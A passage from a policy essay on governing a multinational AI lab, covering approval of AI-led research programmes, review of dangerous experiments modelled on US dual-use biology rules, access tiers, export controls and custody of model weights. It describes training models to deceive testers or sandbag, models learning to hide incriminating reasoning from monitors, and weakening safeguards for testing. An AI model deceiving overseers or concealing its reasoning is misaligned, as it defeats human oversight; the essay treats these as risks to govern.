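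The programme could run until the lab had made as much progress as it would in 180 days at its pace when the council approved the programme. If the pace doubled at the start, the permission would end after 90 days. Because estimates of pace are so uncertain, the agreement should use the higher end of the range and also set a fixed end date. The director would have to stop the projects at once if a model got access or chips outside the programme, if reviewers missed more than one in ten planted faults, or if the forecast pace reached three times the starting pace. Only the council could restart them.

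Hastings-Woodhouse would also put a hard limit on how much internal models may speed up the lab's research. A twofold limit would be hard to enforce while a careful outside team can say only that the speedup is probably between 1.3 and 3 times. Limits on chips and permissions are cruder, but the lab's software can enforce them automatically.

The drawback of approving programmes is that a council can approve one so broad that the approval restricts nothing. "AI-assisted improvement of our models" would cover all of the lab's work. A request should therefore name the goals, the models and the systems those models may change. A renewal request should also include the last programme's findings and the stop conditions it came close to meeting.

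### If automation is already under way

A director could object that requiring approval now comes too late because every serious lab already uses AI in its research, and that any threshold for approval would be arbitrary because the change is gradual. A lab that has to wait for permission will also fall behind labs that do not. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Waiting could therefore put a lab further behind as research speeds up.

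The line is arbitrary, but it can still be useful. Models may improve gradually, but someone has to switch off a review requirement or raise a chip allowance on a particular day. For now, waiting also does less harm than it seems to. METR's account is mainly about AI helping people do research, which the example lab could do without a vote. The lab would have to ask before taking the next step, and METR found that models could not yet do the most important parts of that work alone.

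This reply will weaken as models improve. Once AI-led projects produce most of a rival's progress, a 91-day wait for permission could set the lab back by more than a generation of models. The founders can avoid the first wait by approving an initial programme along with the founding agreement. The lab would then open with permission to run AI-led projects and with conditions for stopping them.

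## Dangerous experiments and changes of research direction

Some of the riskiest work in an AI lab, such as training a model to deceive its testers, doesn't count as a large training run. Biologists have long had a similar problem, since an experiment that shows how a virus could adapt to people may also show someone how to adapt it. They call such work dual-use research, and the United States has issued and revised rules for it since 2012.

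### Two lists and a plan

In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. After the outcry, researchers working on the virus voluntarily stopped until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Meanwhile, the US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set out a method for reviewing research that the government funds or conducts:

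1. The funding agency checks whether a project uses any of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or botulinum toxin.
2. It checks whether the project produces, aims to produce or can reasonably be expected to produce any of seven effects. These include making the agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts.
3. If both answers are yes, the agency decides whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm. If so, the project is "dual use research of concern".
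4. The agency and the researchers then agree on a plan to reduce the risk. They may change the experiment, add security, test whether existing drugs still work, or decide how to publish. If that is not enough, the agency can ask for redactions, classify the work or refuse to fund it.

There is little dispute about whether an experiment uses a listed agent, because scientists know which agents they have. People disagree more about whether it would produce a listed effect, because they have to forecast the result.

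People disagree about who should judge the effects of an experiment. In 2013 the White House science office, OSTP, proposed that researchers report only whether they used a listed biological agent, and that a committee at their institution judge the effects. Of the 14 comments on this point, nine favoured having researchers judge the effects too, according to OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). Four objected that the judgement was subjective or that researchers lacked the expertise. Others warned that committees might also lack expertise and might differ from one university to the next. The final policy made both the researcher and the committee responsible.

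One commenter suggested dropping the agents and keeping only the seven effects. OSTP kept both lists because many institutions had never done such reviews and needed a well-defined scope. The government has since reversed that decision, as the table shows.

| Policy | Agents | Effects | Who classifies the work | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 | 7 | Funding agency | Plan to reduce the risk |
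| 2014 | The same 15 | The same 7 | Researcher, then a committee | Draft plan within 90 days, agency approval within 60 more |
| 2024 | A much longer list, plus any pathogen likely to cause a pandemic | 9, or 4 for pandemic pathogens | Researcher, then committee, then agency | Plan, with a higher-level review for pandemic pathogens |
| 2026 | Any | 7 | Researcher in writing, then committee and agency | Funding ban, or outside review within about 90 days |

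### What the rules caught and missed

The strictest reviews covered very few projects. Under a framework issued in 2017, the US health department had a special group review experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen. The group reviewed four projects in all, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the department's preparedness office. Two of the four had passed scientific review in 2013, but the government paused funding for such experiments in October 2014. The money for those two projects went to other work under the same awards, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. The small number of reviews could mean that such experiments are rare, or that researchers and agencies seldom referred them.

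In 2022 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rebuked Boston University for not asking permission before its scientists altered the Covid virus and tested it on mice. The altered virus was less lethal than the original, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The experiment might therefore have fallen under a rule based on what experts could have expected, but not under one based only on results.

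The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) lengthened the lists that determine which research needs oversight, and defined an effect as "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. Effects that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. COGR, an association of research universities, warned that university committees would have substantially more research to review. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

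A US policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump issued an executive order that told agencies to revise or replace the policy and to suspend funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning it makes a pathogen more dangerous. Several experts found the order vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The order's deadlines passed without a new policy (Reason, 2025), and scientists waited more than 14 months for one.

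The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published on 20 July 2026, keeps the seven effects listed in 2012 almost word for word but drops the list of agents, which it calls a shift to a "risk-based approach". Whatever the biological agent, the government will not fund research that has a substantial risk of one of these effects and could have "significant negative societal consequences". If the research only "could potentially" have such an effect, an outside body reviews it first. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that the policy does not apply to them. Agencies planned to implement the policy in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

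Experience so far suggests that OSTP was right to keep the agents in 2014. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the government paused 40 projects under the executive order in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and it was deliberately left off the 2024 policy's list. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that "gain of function" covers a lot of research that is not high-risk.

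The agencies could still apply the new policy more narrowly than the order is written. But Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 rules, now thinks the outcome could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) expects the broad categories to hold back research on future outbreaks.

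### A definition for AI experiments

A founding agreement can borrow the two lists, with classes of model in place of agents and experimental aims in place of effects. For the example lab, the listed models could be:

- any model whose weights took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to produce, counting all earlier training
- any model that has crossed a capability threshold
- a model of any size, if the experiment concerns biological, chemical or nuclear weapons

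The listed aims could be:

- to make a model deceive its testers, hide its abilities or pursue goals its developers do not want
- to raise its ability to help make weapons or break into networks
- to weaken its safeguards or the software that monitors it, usually to measure how much they contribute
- to make it better at copying itself or avoiding shutdown

An experiment that used a listed model would need review if it had a listed aim, or if relevant experts thought it had at least a one-in-ten chance of producing the same result by accident. The weapons rule has no minimum model size because a small model trained on the right biological data could be more dangerous than a large general one. The 2014 policy likewise covered botulinum toxin in any quantity.

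The definition of a dangerous experiment needs an extra condition for hacking, because almost any training that makes a model a better programmer also makes it a better hacker. Without that condition, the definition could cover half of the lab's work. Unless hacking is the purpose of the experiment, the agreement should count it as dangerous only if the model's score on the lab's standard hacking test is forecast to rise by more than ten percentage points.

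A panel of experts appointed by the council should review these experiments, since most do no lasting harm and governments could not read all the requests. The panel would report its approvals to the council. The council would vote only on experiments that could not stay in a sealed environment, or that would make a model better at helping to make weapons than any model the council had approved.

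The researcher would classify the experiment first, and someone outside the team would check the classification. The panel could then audit a random sample of the experiments that teams had declared exempt. Auditing a quarter of them would detect repeated mislabelling more reliably than a single error. A team that mislabelled one experiment would have a 75% chance of escaping notice, compared with 32% for a team that mislabelled four.

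### Four cases

Suppose testers spend a week trying to get a finished model to explain how to make a toxin. They need no review, because they don't change the model and are trying to measure an ability, not raise it. But testers often also want a version that never refuses, because otherwise they learn only how well the refusals work. Making that version requires review, because weakening safeguards is one of the listed aims, and the lab would need such a version of every large model. Once a year, the panel should approve a standard procedure for making these versions instead of reviewing each one.

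In a second case, a team trains a small model to pretend that it is less capable than it is. Training a model with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about one two-hundredth of the limit, so the team can go ahead without review. This seems right, because such a model could do little harm even if someone copied it, and safety researchers need to try many variants quickly.

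The third case applies the same training to the lab's trillion-parameter model. The extra training might use less than a thousandth of the original compute, so the rule for training runs would not cover it. The definition does, because it includes the compute used to produce the original weights. The panel should first ask why the lab can't use a small model. One good reason may be that a small model's deception is too easy to spot to be a useful test of the lab's detection tools.

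If the panel agrees, the plan to reduce the risk could require the team to:

- keep the model in a sealed environment, with a short list of people who may use it
- label the weights clearly, so that nobody deploys them by mistake
- keep the model's output out of the training data for other models
- delete the weights by a fixed date

The fourth case starts as harmless work. A team trains a model to plan chemistry experiments for better batteries, and at the third checkpoint its score on a test of chemical weapons knowledge jumps by 15 points. Under the 2024 policy, a biologist in this position had to stop and notify the funding agency. In 2026 the US government added a 24-hour deadline for reporting work that may fall under the ban. An AI lab can adopt the same rule without losing much, since the team can save the weights, restrict access to them and resume later if the panel agrees.

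American scientists who fail to recognise and report an unexpected danger can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The lab should not copy this penalty, because it might discourage researchers from running the tests that would reveal a problem. The lab should instead protect anyone who reports promptly, punish concealment, and require the tests at fixed checkpoints so that researchers cannot skip them.

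### Where the comparison with biology fails

A pathogen is a physical thing that someone has to obtain, store and handle in a suitable laboratory, so inspectors have something to count. The listed classes of model, by contrast, are defined only by thresholds that drafters set along a continuous range of abilities, and those thresholds will need to change as small models improve.

A model is also much easier to copy than a virus. The method for making a model deceptive may be even easier to take, since a few thousand training examples might be enough to do the same to another model. But a lab that controls every copy of a model can delete them all, which nobody can do with a virus that has started to spread. An AI experiment can therefore be safer than a biological one while the model and method stay inside the lab, but much harder to contain if someone leaks either.

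The most important difference from biology is that AI safety research often needs a model with the dangerous property. Staff cannot test whether a monitor catches deception without a model that deceives. Biologists make a similar argument about vaccines, and the 2026 policy says agencies should weigh such benefits. But biologists can often learn about a disease from the natural pathogen, while a lab may have no natural example of a model that deceives skilfully. A funding ban like the American one would stop some of the most useful safety work, so a multinational lab should review these experiments instead of prohibiting them.

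The American rules don't settle how to treat software either. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when used to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. An interagency group will only monitor how biology and AI develop together, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

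### Banning lines of research

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further than reviewing single experiments. It restricts five kinds of research:

- better methods for making frontier models, if they increase the models' abilities or efficiency
- training methods that work across scattered computers or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
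- more powerful or efficient chip designs

An international agency would class each activity as either "banned" or "controlled", which means that governments monitor it. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. To check compliance, the agency could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, monitor where they live and work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

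The obvious objection is that these categories cover ordinary science. A statistician who finds a faster way to fit weather models may also have found a faster way to train a frontier model. The third category includes decades of university research on systems that reason with logical rules. The agency could class most of this work as controlled and leave it alone, but scientists would then depend on its discretion, and that kind of dependence has recently caused problems for tuberculosis researchers.

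American law would be another obstacle. Mark and Scher conclude that using a classification scheme to stop people from releasing AI research would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it is published. US courts presume such bans are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Secrecy can work, however. Mark and Scher note that in 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of. If one result can matter that much, governments may sometimes be justified in restricting research.

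A multinational lab can avoid most of this dispute because it only has to bind its own staff, who accept the rules when they take the job. It should still say in advance what it may withhold, especially if it promises open science, as EFAI does. It could also borrow the draft treaty's procedure for letting researchers ask where a boundary lies. At the lab, the panel's written answer should be binding, so that a team that follows it cannot be penalized later.

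### When a change of direction needs a vote

The governments may also want a say when the lab changes what it is trying to build, but "a major change of research direction" is too vague to use as a trigger for approval. When AI companies began training models to reason at length, a director could have called it the next experiment, since much of the underlying design stayed the same, while a government could have called it the biggest change in years. EFAI's founders want to go beyond large language models, and they might likewise disagree about whether going back to them was a change of direction or a sensible retreat.

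Vague wording also gives governments an excuse to demand a vote on projects they dislike for other reasons. Researchers often recognise a change of direction only afterwards, when one of twenty small projects has turned out to matter. The agreement should define a change of direction by markers that an inspector can check.

The most important marker is the loss of readable reasoning. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and staff or software can check that writing for signs of cheating. The writing doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, but reading it is one of the easiest ways to supervise a model. A lab could lose this check by letting a model pass strings of numbers from one step to the next instead of words, which might be more efficient. It could also lose it by rewarding reasoning that looks innocent, because the model might then learn to leave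 out the incriminating parts.

Inspectors can find both methods in the training code. The director should need a vote before using either on a model above 10²⁵ FLOP that the lab intends to use or release. Small experiments should not need a vote, because safety researchers need to study these methods.

Reasoning can also become unreadable gradually, without any decision to change the method. To detect this, staff could collect 200 tasks on which each new model is known to have cheated and have reviewers look for the cheating using only the model's written reasoning. If reviewers caught 90% of the cases for earlier models, a fall below 80% would require a vote. Chance alone would rarely cause such a fall, since the standard error at 90% is about two percentage points.

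A vote on this marker could be difficult. If unreadable reasoning makes models much better, rivals will probably adopt it, and the lab may have to choose between falling behind and no longer knowing what its models are doing. That is a choice about which risks to accept, so the governments should make it.

A second marker is a model that keeps learning after release. Its weights change as people use it, so the public no longer has the model that staff tested. The limit on later training would take effect far too late. If the trillion-parameter model learned from ten billion tokens of conversation a day, it would use 6 × 10²² FLOP daily and need 200 days to reach a tenth of its original compute, but its behaviour might change in the first week. The lab should therefore need a vote before it lets any released model update its weights without a new round of tests. A model that only keeps written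 notes about a user would not count, because its weights stay the same and staff can read the notes.

The third marker is a shift in the compute budget. The council already approves a yearly compute plan, so the agreement can require a vote if the director moves more than 15% of the year's compute from the purposes in the plan to other uses. At the example lab that is 131 million chip-hours. The limit should apply to the total moved over the year, or the director could make two moves of 8% without a vote.

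A single threshold of 15% would miss cuts to small programmes. If safety research received 8% of the compute, the director could close it without reaching the threshold. A vote should also be necessary if any programme named in the plan loses more than a third of its share. The plan has to describe each programme specifically enough that nobody can move chips from "safety" to "capabilities" by renaming a project.

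Any such list will become outdated. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that AlphaGo, a state-of-the-art Go-playing system in 2016, does not fit neatly into the training stages developers use today. The draft lets the head of its agency change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The example lab's panel could have the same power to add a marker or a listed aim, as long as the council could hold a special meeting within the 30 days.

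## Access for non-member states, companies and outside researchers

Once the council has approved a model for release, someone still has to decide which outsiders may use it and how much of it they may see. There are six main forms of access, starting with the one that gives away least:

- Public chat: a person types a question into an app and reads the answer. The lab can filter both.
- Programming interface: the customer's own software sends the questions, perhaps thousands a minute, and can connect the model to other tools. A competitor can also collect the answers for distillation.
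- Interface with fewer safeguards: the model answers requests it would normally refuse, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw.
- Fine-tuning: the customer supplies examples and the lab trains a separate copy on them. The lab keeps the weights, but a few hundred harmful examples may be enough to undo the model's refusals.
- Inspection of internals: a researcher reads the numbers the model computes while it works, for example to look for deception that its answers don't show. These numbers can also reveal how the lab built the model.
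- On-site work: a visitor sees training code, unreleased models and colleagues' plans. The lab can take back the visitor's badge, but not what the visitor has learned.

The order is only approximate. Chatting with an unreleased model that can break into networks may give away more than inspecting every part of a two-year-old model, so an approval has to specify both the model and the form of access.

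The vote on release already covers who can use the model through public chat and the ordinary interface, so the council has no reason to review individual customers. Approving recipients becomes worthwhile when the lab removes safeguards, because the user's identity is then the main protection left. The same exploit code can help a hospital's security team or a blackmailer. Fine-tuning also needs this approval unless the lab screens the training examples and tests the resulting model as it would any other new version.

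### Non-member states

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's draft treaty, dealt with outsiders mainly by letting them join. Its founders committed in 1964 to a single satellite system open to all states. The permanent agreements of 1973 had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Countries that joined late got satellite service, the right to own ground stations and free access to technical information, but little power, because the interim agreements limited all new members together to 17% of the votes. Intelsat also sold satellite capacity to countries that never joined.

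Intelsat's rule against price discrimination helped poorer countries. When competition forced the organisation to cut its prices in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere. This was one reason rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

An AI lab can copy Intelsat's pricing rule more easily than its openness. Each new country made Intelsat's network more useful to the others by giving them more people to call. Another government with a capable model brings the members no such benefit, and it might use the model to attack them.

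Forethought's draft treats non-member states according to their conduct. A state is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not engaged in cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. It can buy access to released models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. The draft also promises such states that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. States not in good standing lose all these benefits and any AI-related trade.

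Access and trade would matter far more to most countries than their share of the profits, which would be small. The draft reserves 10% of the equity for states in good standing and divides half of that stake equally among them. With 150 such states, each would get about 0.03% of the equity from the equal division, plus a share based on population.

One objection is that access becomes a reward for obedience. Inspectors may be able to check whether a state has trained a large model, but "aggressive action" could mean almost anything, including a trade dispute. The draft also doesn't say whether states start in good standing. Decisions about standing need two thirds of the votes, and the United States has 52%, enough to block a decision. It could therefore keep any country out if states need a vote to gain good standing, or protect any country if they need a vote to lose it. In the example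 lab, where a decision needs seven of ten votes, any four governments would have the same power.

MacAskill has good reason to attach some conditions, since a country that benefits from the project has less incentive to steal its weights or race against it. That justifies the condition on training and a narrow one on attacks against the lab or its members, but not cutting off a country's hospitals because of how its government voted at the United Nations. States should start in good standing, and the agreement should protect ordinary access for public services even if a state loses that standing.

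### Companies and trusted-user programmes

AI companies already limit which customers can use their models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access and compared them on a published flaw in web software. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploits the flaw. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the code and a practice server to try it on, but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a smaller group, built a tool for live targets and tested it on the practice server.

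OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable. Such training can have a very large effect. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that a later version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's own test, compared with 1.5% for the standard model. Some safeguards and monitoring remain, but protection now depends heavily on choosing the right users.

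By late November OpenAI had two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue, while Red is limited to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. Only Red users get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest general model. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, also requires a separate approval. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell or share their access.

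OpenAI publishes four factors it considers when reviewing applicants: verification of identity and trust, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. The company does not say how it weighs the factors, how long a decision takes or how to appeal. The fourth factor probably favours a large security firm over a small town's waterworks, which may need the help more. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad.

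Governments have used cruder criteria. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the US government, when it began to ease its June restrictions on Anthropic, cleared Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French hospital could not qualify, however secure its network. A lab partly funded by France could hardly use the same rule.

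A lab that belongs to ten governments has less freedom to choose its customers than a private company does. It will face complaints whenever it turns down a firm from a member state, and pressure to admit firms with contacts in a ministry. It therefore needs to publish criteria that an outsider can check, such as "operates a hospital, a power grid or a water supply", and give a written reason for every refusal.

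### Researchers and the risk of shutting out critics

Government testers tend to get the earliest access. In late 2024, British and American government institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under voluntary agreements. But access achieves little if the tester lacks staff. The American order of June 2026 made three agencies responsible for setting up the tests. One of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its workforce, according to the Brennan Center.

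Independent evaluators depend on a company's goodwill for access, so those who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Anthropic gave METR unusually generous access for its assessment, but still decided how much of the evidence the public could read.

Other researchers mostly have the same interface as any customer. If they test the model's safeguards, their requests look like an attacker's, and they can lose their accounts.

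A multinational lab might treat critics worse than a company does. The director wants good reviews, and so do the governments, which have spent public money on the model and may have promised voters that it is safe. If the council decided which researchers get access, it would have the same conflict of interest as the director.

The lab's director should judge outside researchers who apply for access on skill and security, never on what they are likely to conclude. A rejected researcher should be able to appeal to the panel of experts that reviews dangerous experiments. If 40 qualified teams apply for ten places, the lab could choose five and draw the other five by lottery, so that every qualified critic has a chance of getting in. The lab may take up to 30 days to check a finished report for secrets, after which the researchers can publish it. The lab should keep accounts registered for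 safety testing open as long as the researchers follow agreed limits and report what they find.

### When showing something to a foreigner is an export

Export law can override all of these choices. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, showing controlled code to a French colleague in California counts as an export to France. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. The law firm Buchalter (2026) lists encryption architecture, chipmaking processes and certain AI training parameters among the things an employer may need a licence to share.

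The letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 extended export controls to people who only use a model remotely. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) explains one argument for this, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that officials who fear a leak should stop the access first and settle the technical question later. The government could also point to distillation. If a rival can copy a model's abilities from its answers, using the model may give away the technology.

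Rozenshtein considers a third argument, that some answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. But the letter named the models, not particular answers.

The arguments that the existing controls do not cover remote access look stronger. Mayer Brown points out that the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if they already covered it.

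An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. It also argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat a deemed export, because the deemed-export rule exempts object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

A legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

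In November the department regulated access to chips instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also formally removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

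The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, less than 1% of the example lab's chips. A European lab that buys American chips and rents out computing time could therefore need the US government's permission to serve some customers, whatever its own council had decided.

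Under the narrow reading of "export", the host country can restrict foreign staff who handle weights or controlled code. This alone could stop the example lab's work, because if it recruits equally from its ten members, nine in ten of its engineers are foreigners in the host country. Under the broad reading, the host could also cut off every foreign user, including the other nine governments.

The founders should settle export terms with the host country before they choose a site. The host can license in advance all staff from member states and every class of recipient that the council approves. It should also agree in writing that using a model through an interface does not count as an export. The US Commerce Department granted a small exemption of this kind on 26 June, when it let foreign employees of Anthropic and its approved partners use Mythos 5.

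### A draft rule

If 2,000 organisations applied for special access in a year, the council would face 500 applications at each meeting. It can vote on classes of recipient instead:

1. The council approves each class of recipient, the models it may use, the highest form of access and the conditions.
2. The director admits applicants who belong to a class and meet its conditions, and gives written reasons for refusals.
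3. The council votes on any applicant outside the approved classes, any access above a class's limit, and any body that an excluded state controls.
4. Every quarter, the director sends the council a list of admissions, refusals and withdrawals.

The example lab could begin with five classes.

| Class | Highest form of access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| General public and ordinary businesses | Interface | Terms of use, monitoring for misuse |
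| Public services, in member and non-member states | Fine-tuning | Lab screens the examples and retests the model |
| Operators and defenders of essential services | Fewer safeguards, for cybersecurity only | Verified identity, named users, no resale |
| Universities and independent evaluators | Inspection of internals | Vetting of each person, sealed environment, right to publish |
| Members' government AI institutes | On-site work | Vetting of each person, security clearance |

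Nobody admitted under these classes receives a copy of the weights, and armed forces need a separate rule. The main weakness is that a director could interpret a class too broadly, for example by treating a firm that sells hacking tools as a defender of essential services, so the council's inspectors should check a sample of admissions each year.

### Three applications

Suppose the health ministry of a non-member state wants to fine-tune a model on medical notes in its own language. It is a public service, so the director can admit it without a vote, and the lab trains and tests the copy. A year later there is an outbreak, and the ministry asks for a version that will answer virus questions that the normal safeguards block. This exceeds the limit for its class, so the request must go to the council, which may not meet for three months. Because the ministry needs answers more than access,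 the lab's own biologists can put the questions to the model and pass on what is safe to share.

The second applicant is an AI company that competes with the lab and is based in a member state. It wants access to the ordinary interface and to the version with fewer safeguards, which it would use to test the security of its data centres. The director may be tempted to refuse because the company could distil the model, but the company's government will press for approval.

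Under the rule, the firm gets access to the interface on the same terms as any business, including a ban on using its answers to train competing models. Monitoring can catch bulk copying, since ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each make an obvious pattern. It will probably miss a few thousand well-chosen questions, a risk the lab has to accept with every customer. The request for fewer safeguards goes to the council unless the firm's data centres count as an essential service, a term the class should define. The firm's home government should abstain from any vote.

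The university is the hardest of the three cases. A team of twelve at a university in a member state wants to inspect a model's internals for signs of deception, and two of the twelve are citizens of a state that the council has excluded. The rule deliberately covers only bodies that an excluded state controls, so it does not bar the two researchers. A passport is poor evidence of whom someone works for, and a spy can easily hold one from a member state. The excluded state could still threaten the two researchers' families at home. Vetting should consider that risk for everyone on the team, since others may have relatives there too.

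Export law might still block the two researchers from non-member states. Unlike users, who see only answers, they would read the model's internals, so the host could plausibly treat their access as a release of technology. If the host's advance licence covers only citizens of member states, the two would need their own licences. The lab should apply for these while the other ten begin work, rather than reject the whole team to avoid the paperwork.

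## Model weights: custody, national copies and publication

No class of outside user receives the weights, because the lab cannot take back a file the way it can close an account. Anyone with a copy can run it, alter it and pass it on, and the lab may never find out. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

"Transferring the weights" can mean four different acts, which need different rules:

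- Moving them between the lab's own sites: engineers do this constantly, because the lab serves users from several data centres. The council should approve each site once, including its security and the country it is in, and leave the copying to the director.
- Giving a member state a copy: the government then runs the model on machines the lab doesn't control. This should need a vote every time.
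- Licensing them to a contractor: a company holds the weights so that it can run, adapt or sell the model. The council should approve the company, the purpose and the date by which it must delete the weights. A cloud company that only rents out machines can count as a lab site if the lab's staff control the software.
- Publishing them: anyone can download the model, permanently. This should also need a vote, except perhaps in a lab whose purpose is to publish.

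The rule should cover compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and snapshots from training, or someone could hand over a slightly different file and claim that the weights never left.

Owning a model gives a lab little protection against misuse if another company holds the weights. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the international organisation owns the models, but a contracted company develops them. If the company trains them on its own machines, it has the weights from the start. The organisation could sue over a misused copy, but it could not be sure of getting every copy back. A lab that contracts out its training should therefore control the machines used for it.

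### Why a member might want its own copy

A member state can fairly point out that it helped pay for the model. It may also want to use the model on tax records or intelligence files that it won't send to another country. (Military use of a national copy raises further questions.)

But the strongest argument is probably that access could be cut off, which became much easier to imagine when the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) argues that the suspension showed how quickly decisions made outside Europe can change access to critical AI. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a Reuters report that China may consider its own limits, so switching to Chinese suppliers might not help.

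A national copy only partly protects a member against being cut off. The copy stays as it was when delivered, so after a year without access the member has a year-old model. The member also needs chips to run it. Suppose a million public employees each use 20,000 tokens a day, and the model uses 50 billion of its weights for each token. At two operations per weight, this requires 2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. If each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second while serving users, the government needs about 230 chips on average, and perhaps 1,000 to handle busy hours.

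Each copy also gives thieves another place to steal from. If every site that holds the weights has a 2% chance each year of having them stolen, the chance of a theft over five years is 10% for a single site and 67% for the lab plus ten national copies. These figures assume that the risks are independent and equal, but in practice a thief would look for the government with the worst security.

National copies end joint control too. If the council suspended a model because of a dangerous fault, a member with its own copy could keep using it. Once one government has a copy, the other nine will find it hard to explain at home why they don't have one.

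### The Quebec Agreement

Britain once relied on an American promise of access to a joint technology, and the United States did not keep it. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill signed that August, pooled the two countries' work on the atomic bomb. Each country agreed not to use the bomb against third parties, or share information about the project with them, without the other's consent.

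Even between the partners, access depended on the kind of information. Members of a joint committee (three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian) and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange ideas with people in the other country who worked on the same part of the research. Knowledge of how to design, build and run large plants could be shared only under special arrangements that the committee had to approve.

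The rule about third parties worked at least once. In 1944 the Americans discovered that Britain had secretly agreed to share nuclear information with France after the war, in exchange for the use of French patents. The United States and Canada objected, and Britain broke its promise to France.

The promise of continued access did much worse. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy, apparently misfiled in his papers. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a new memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

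Britain wanted help with reactors for making plutonium. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson, recounts the dispute.

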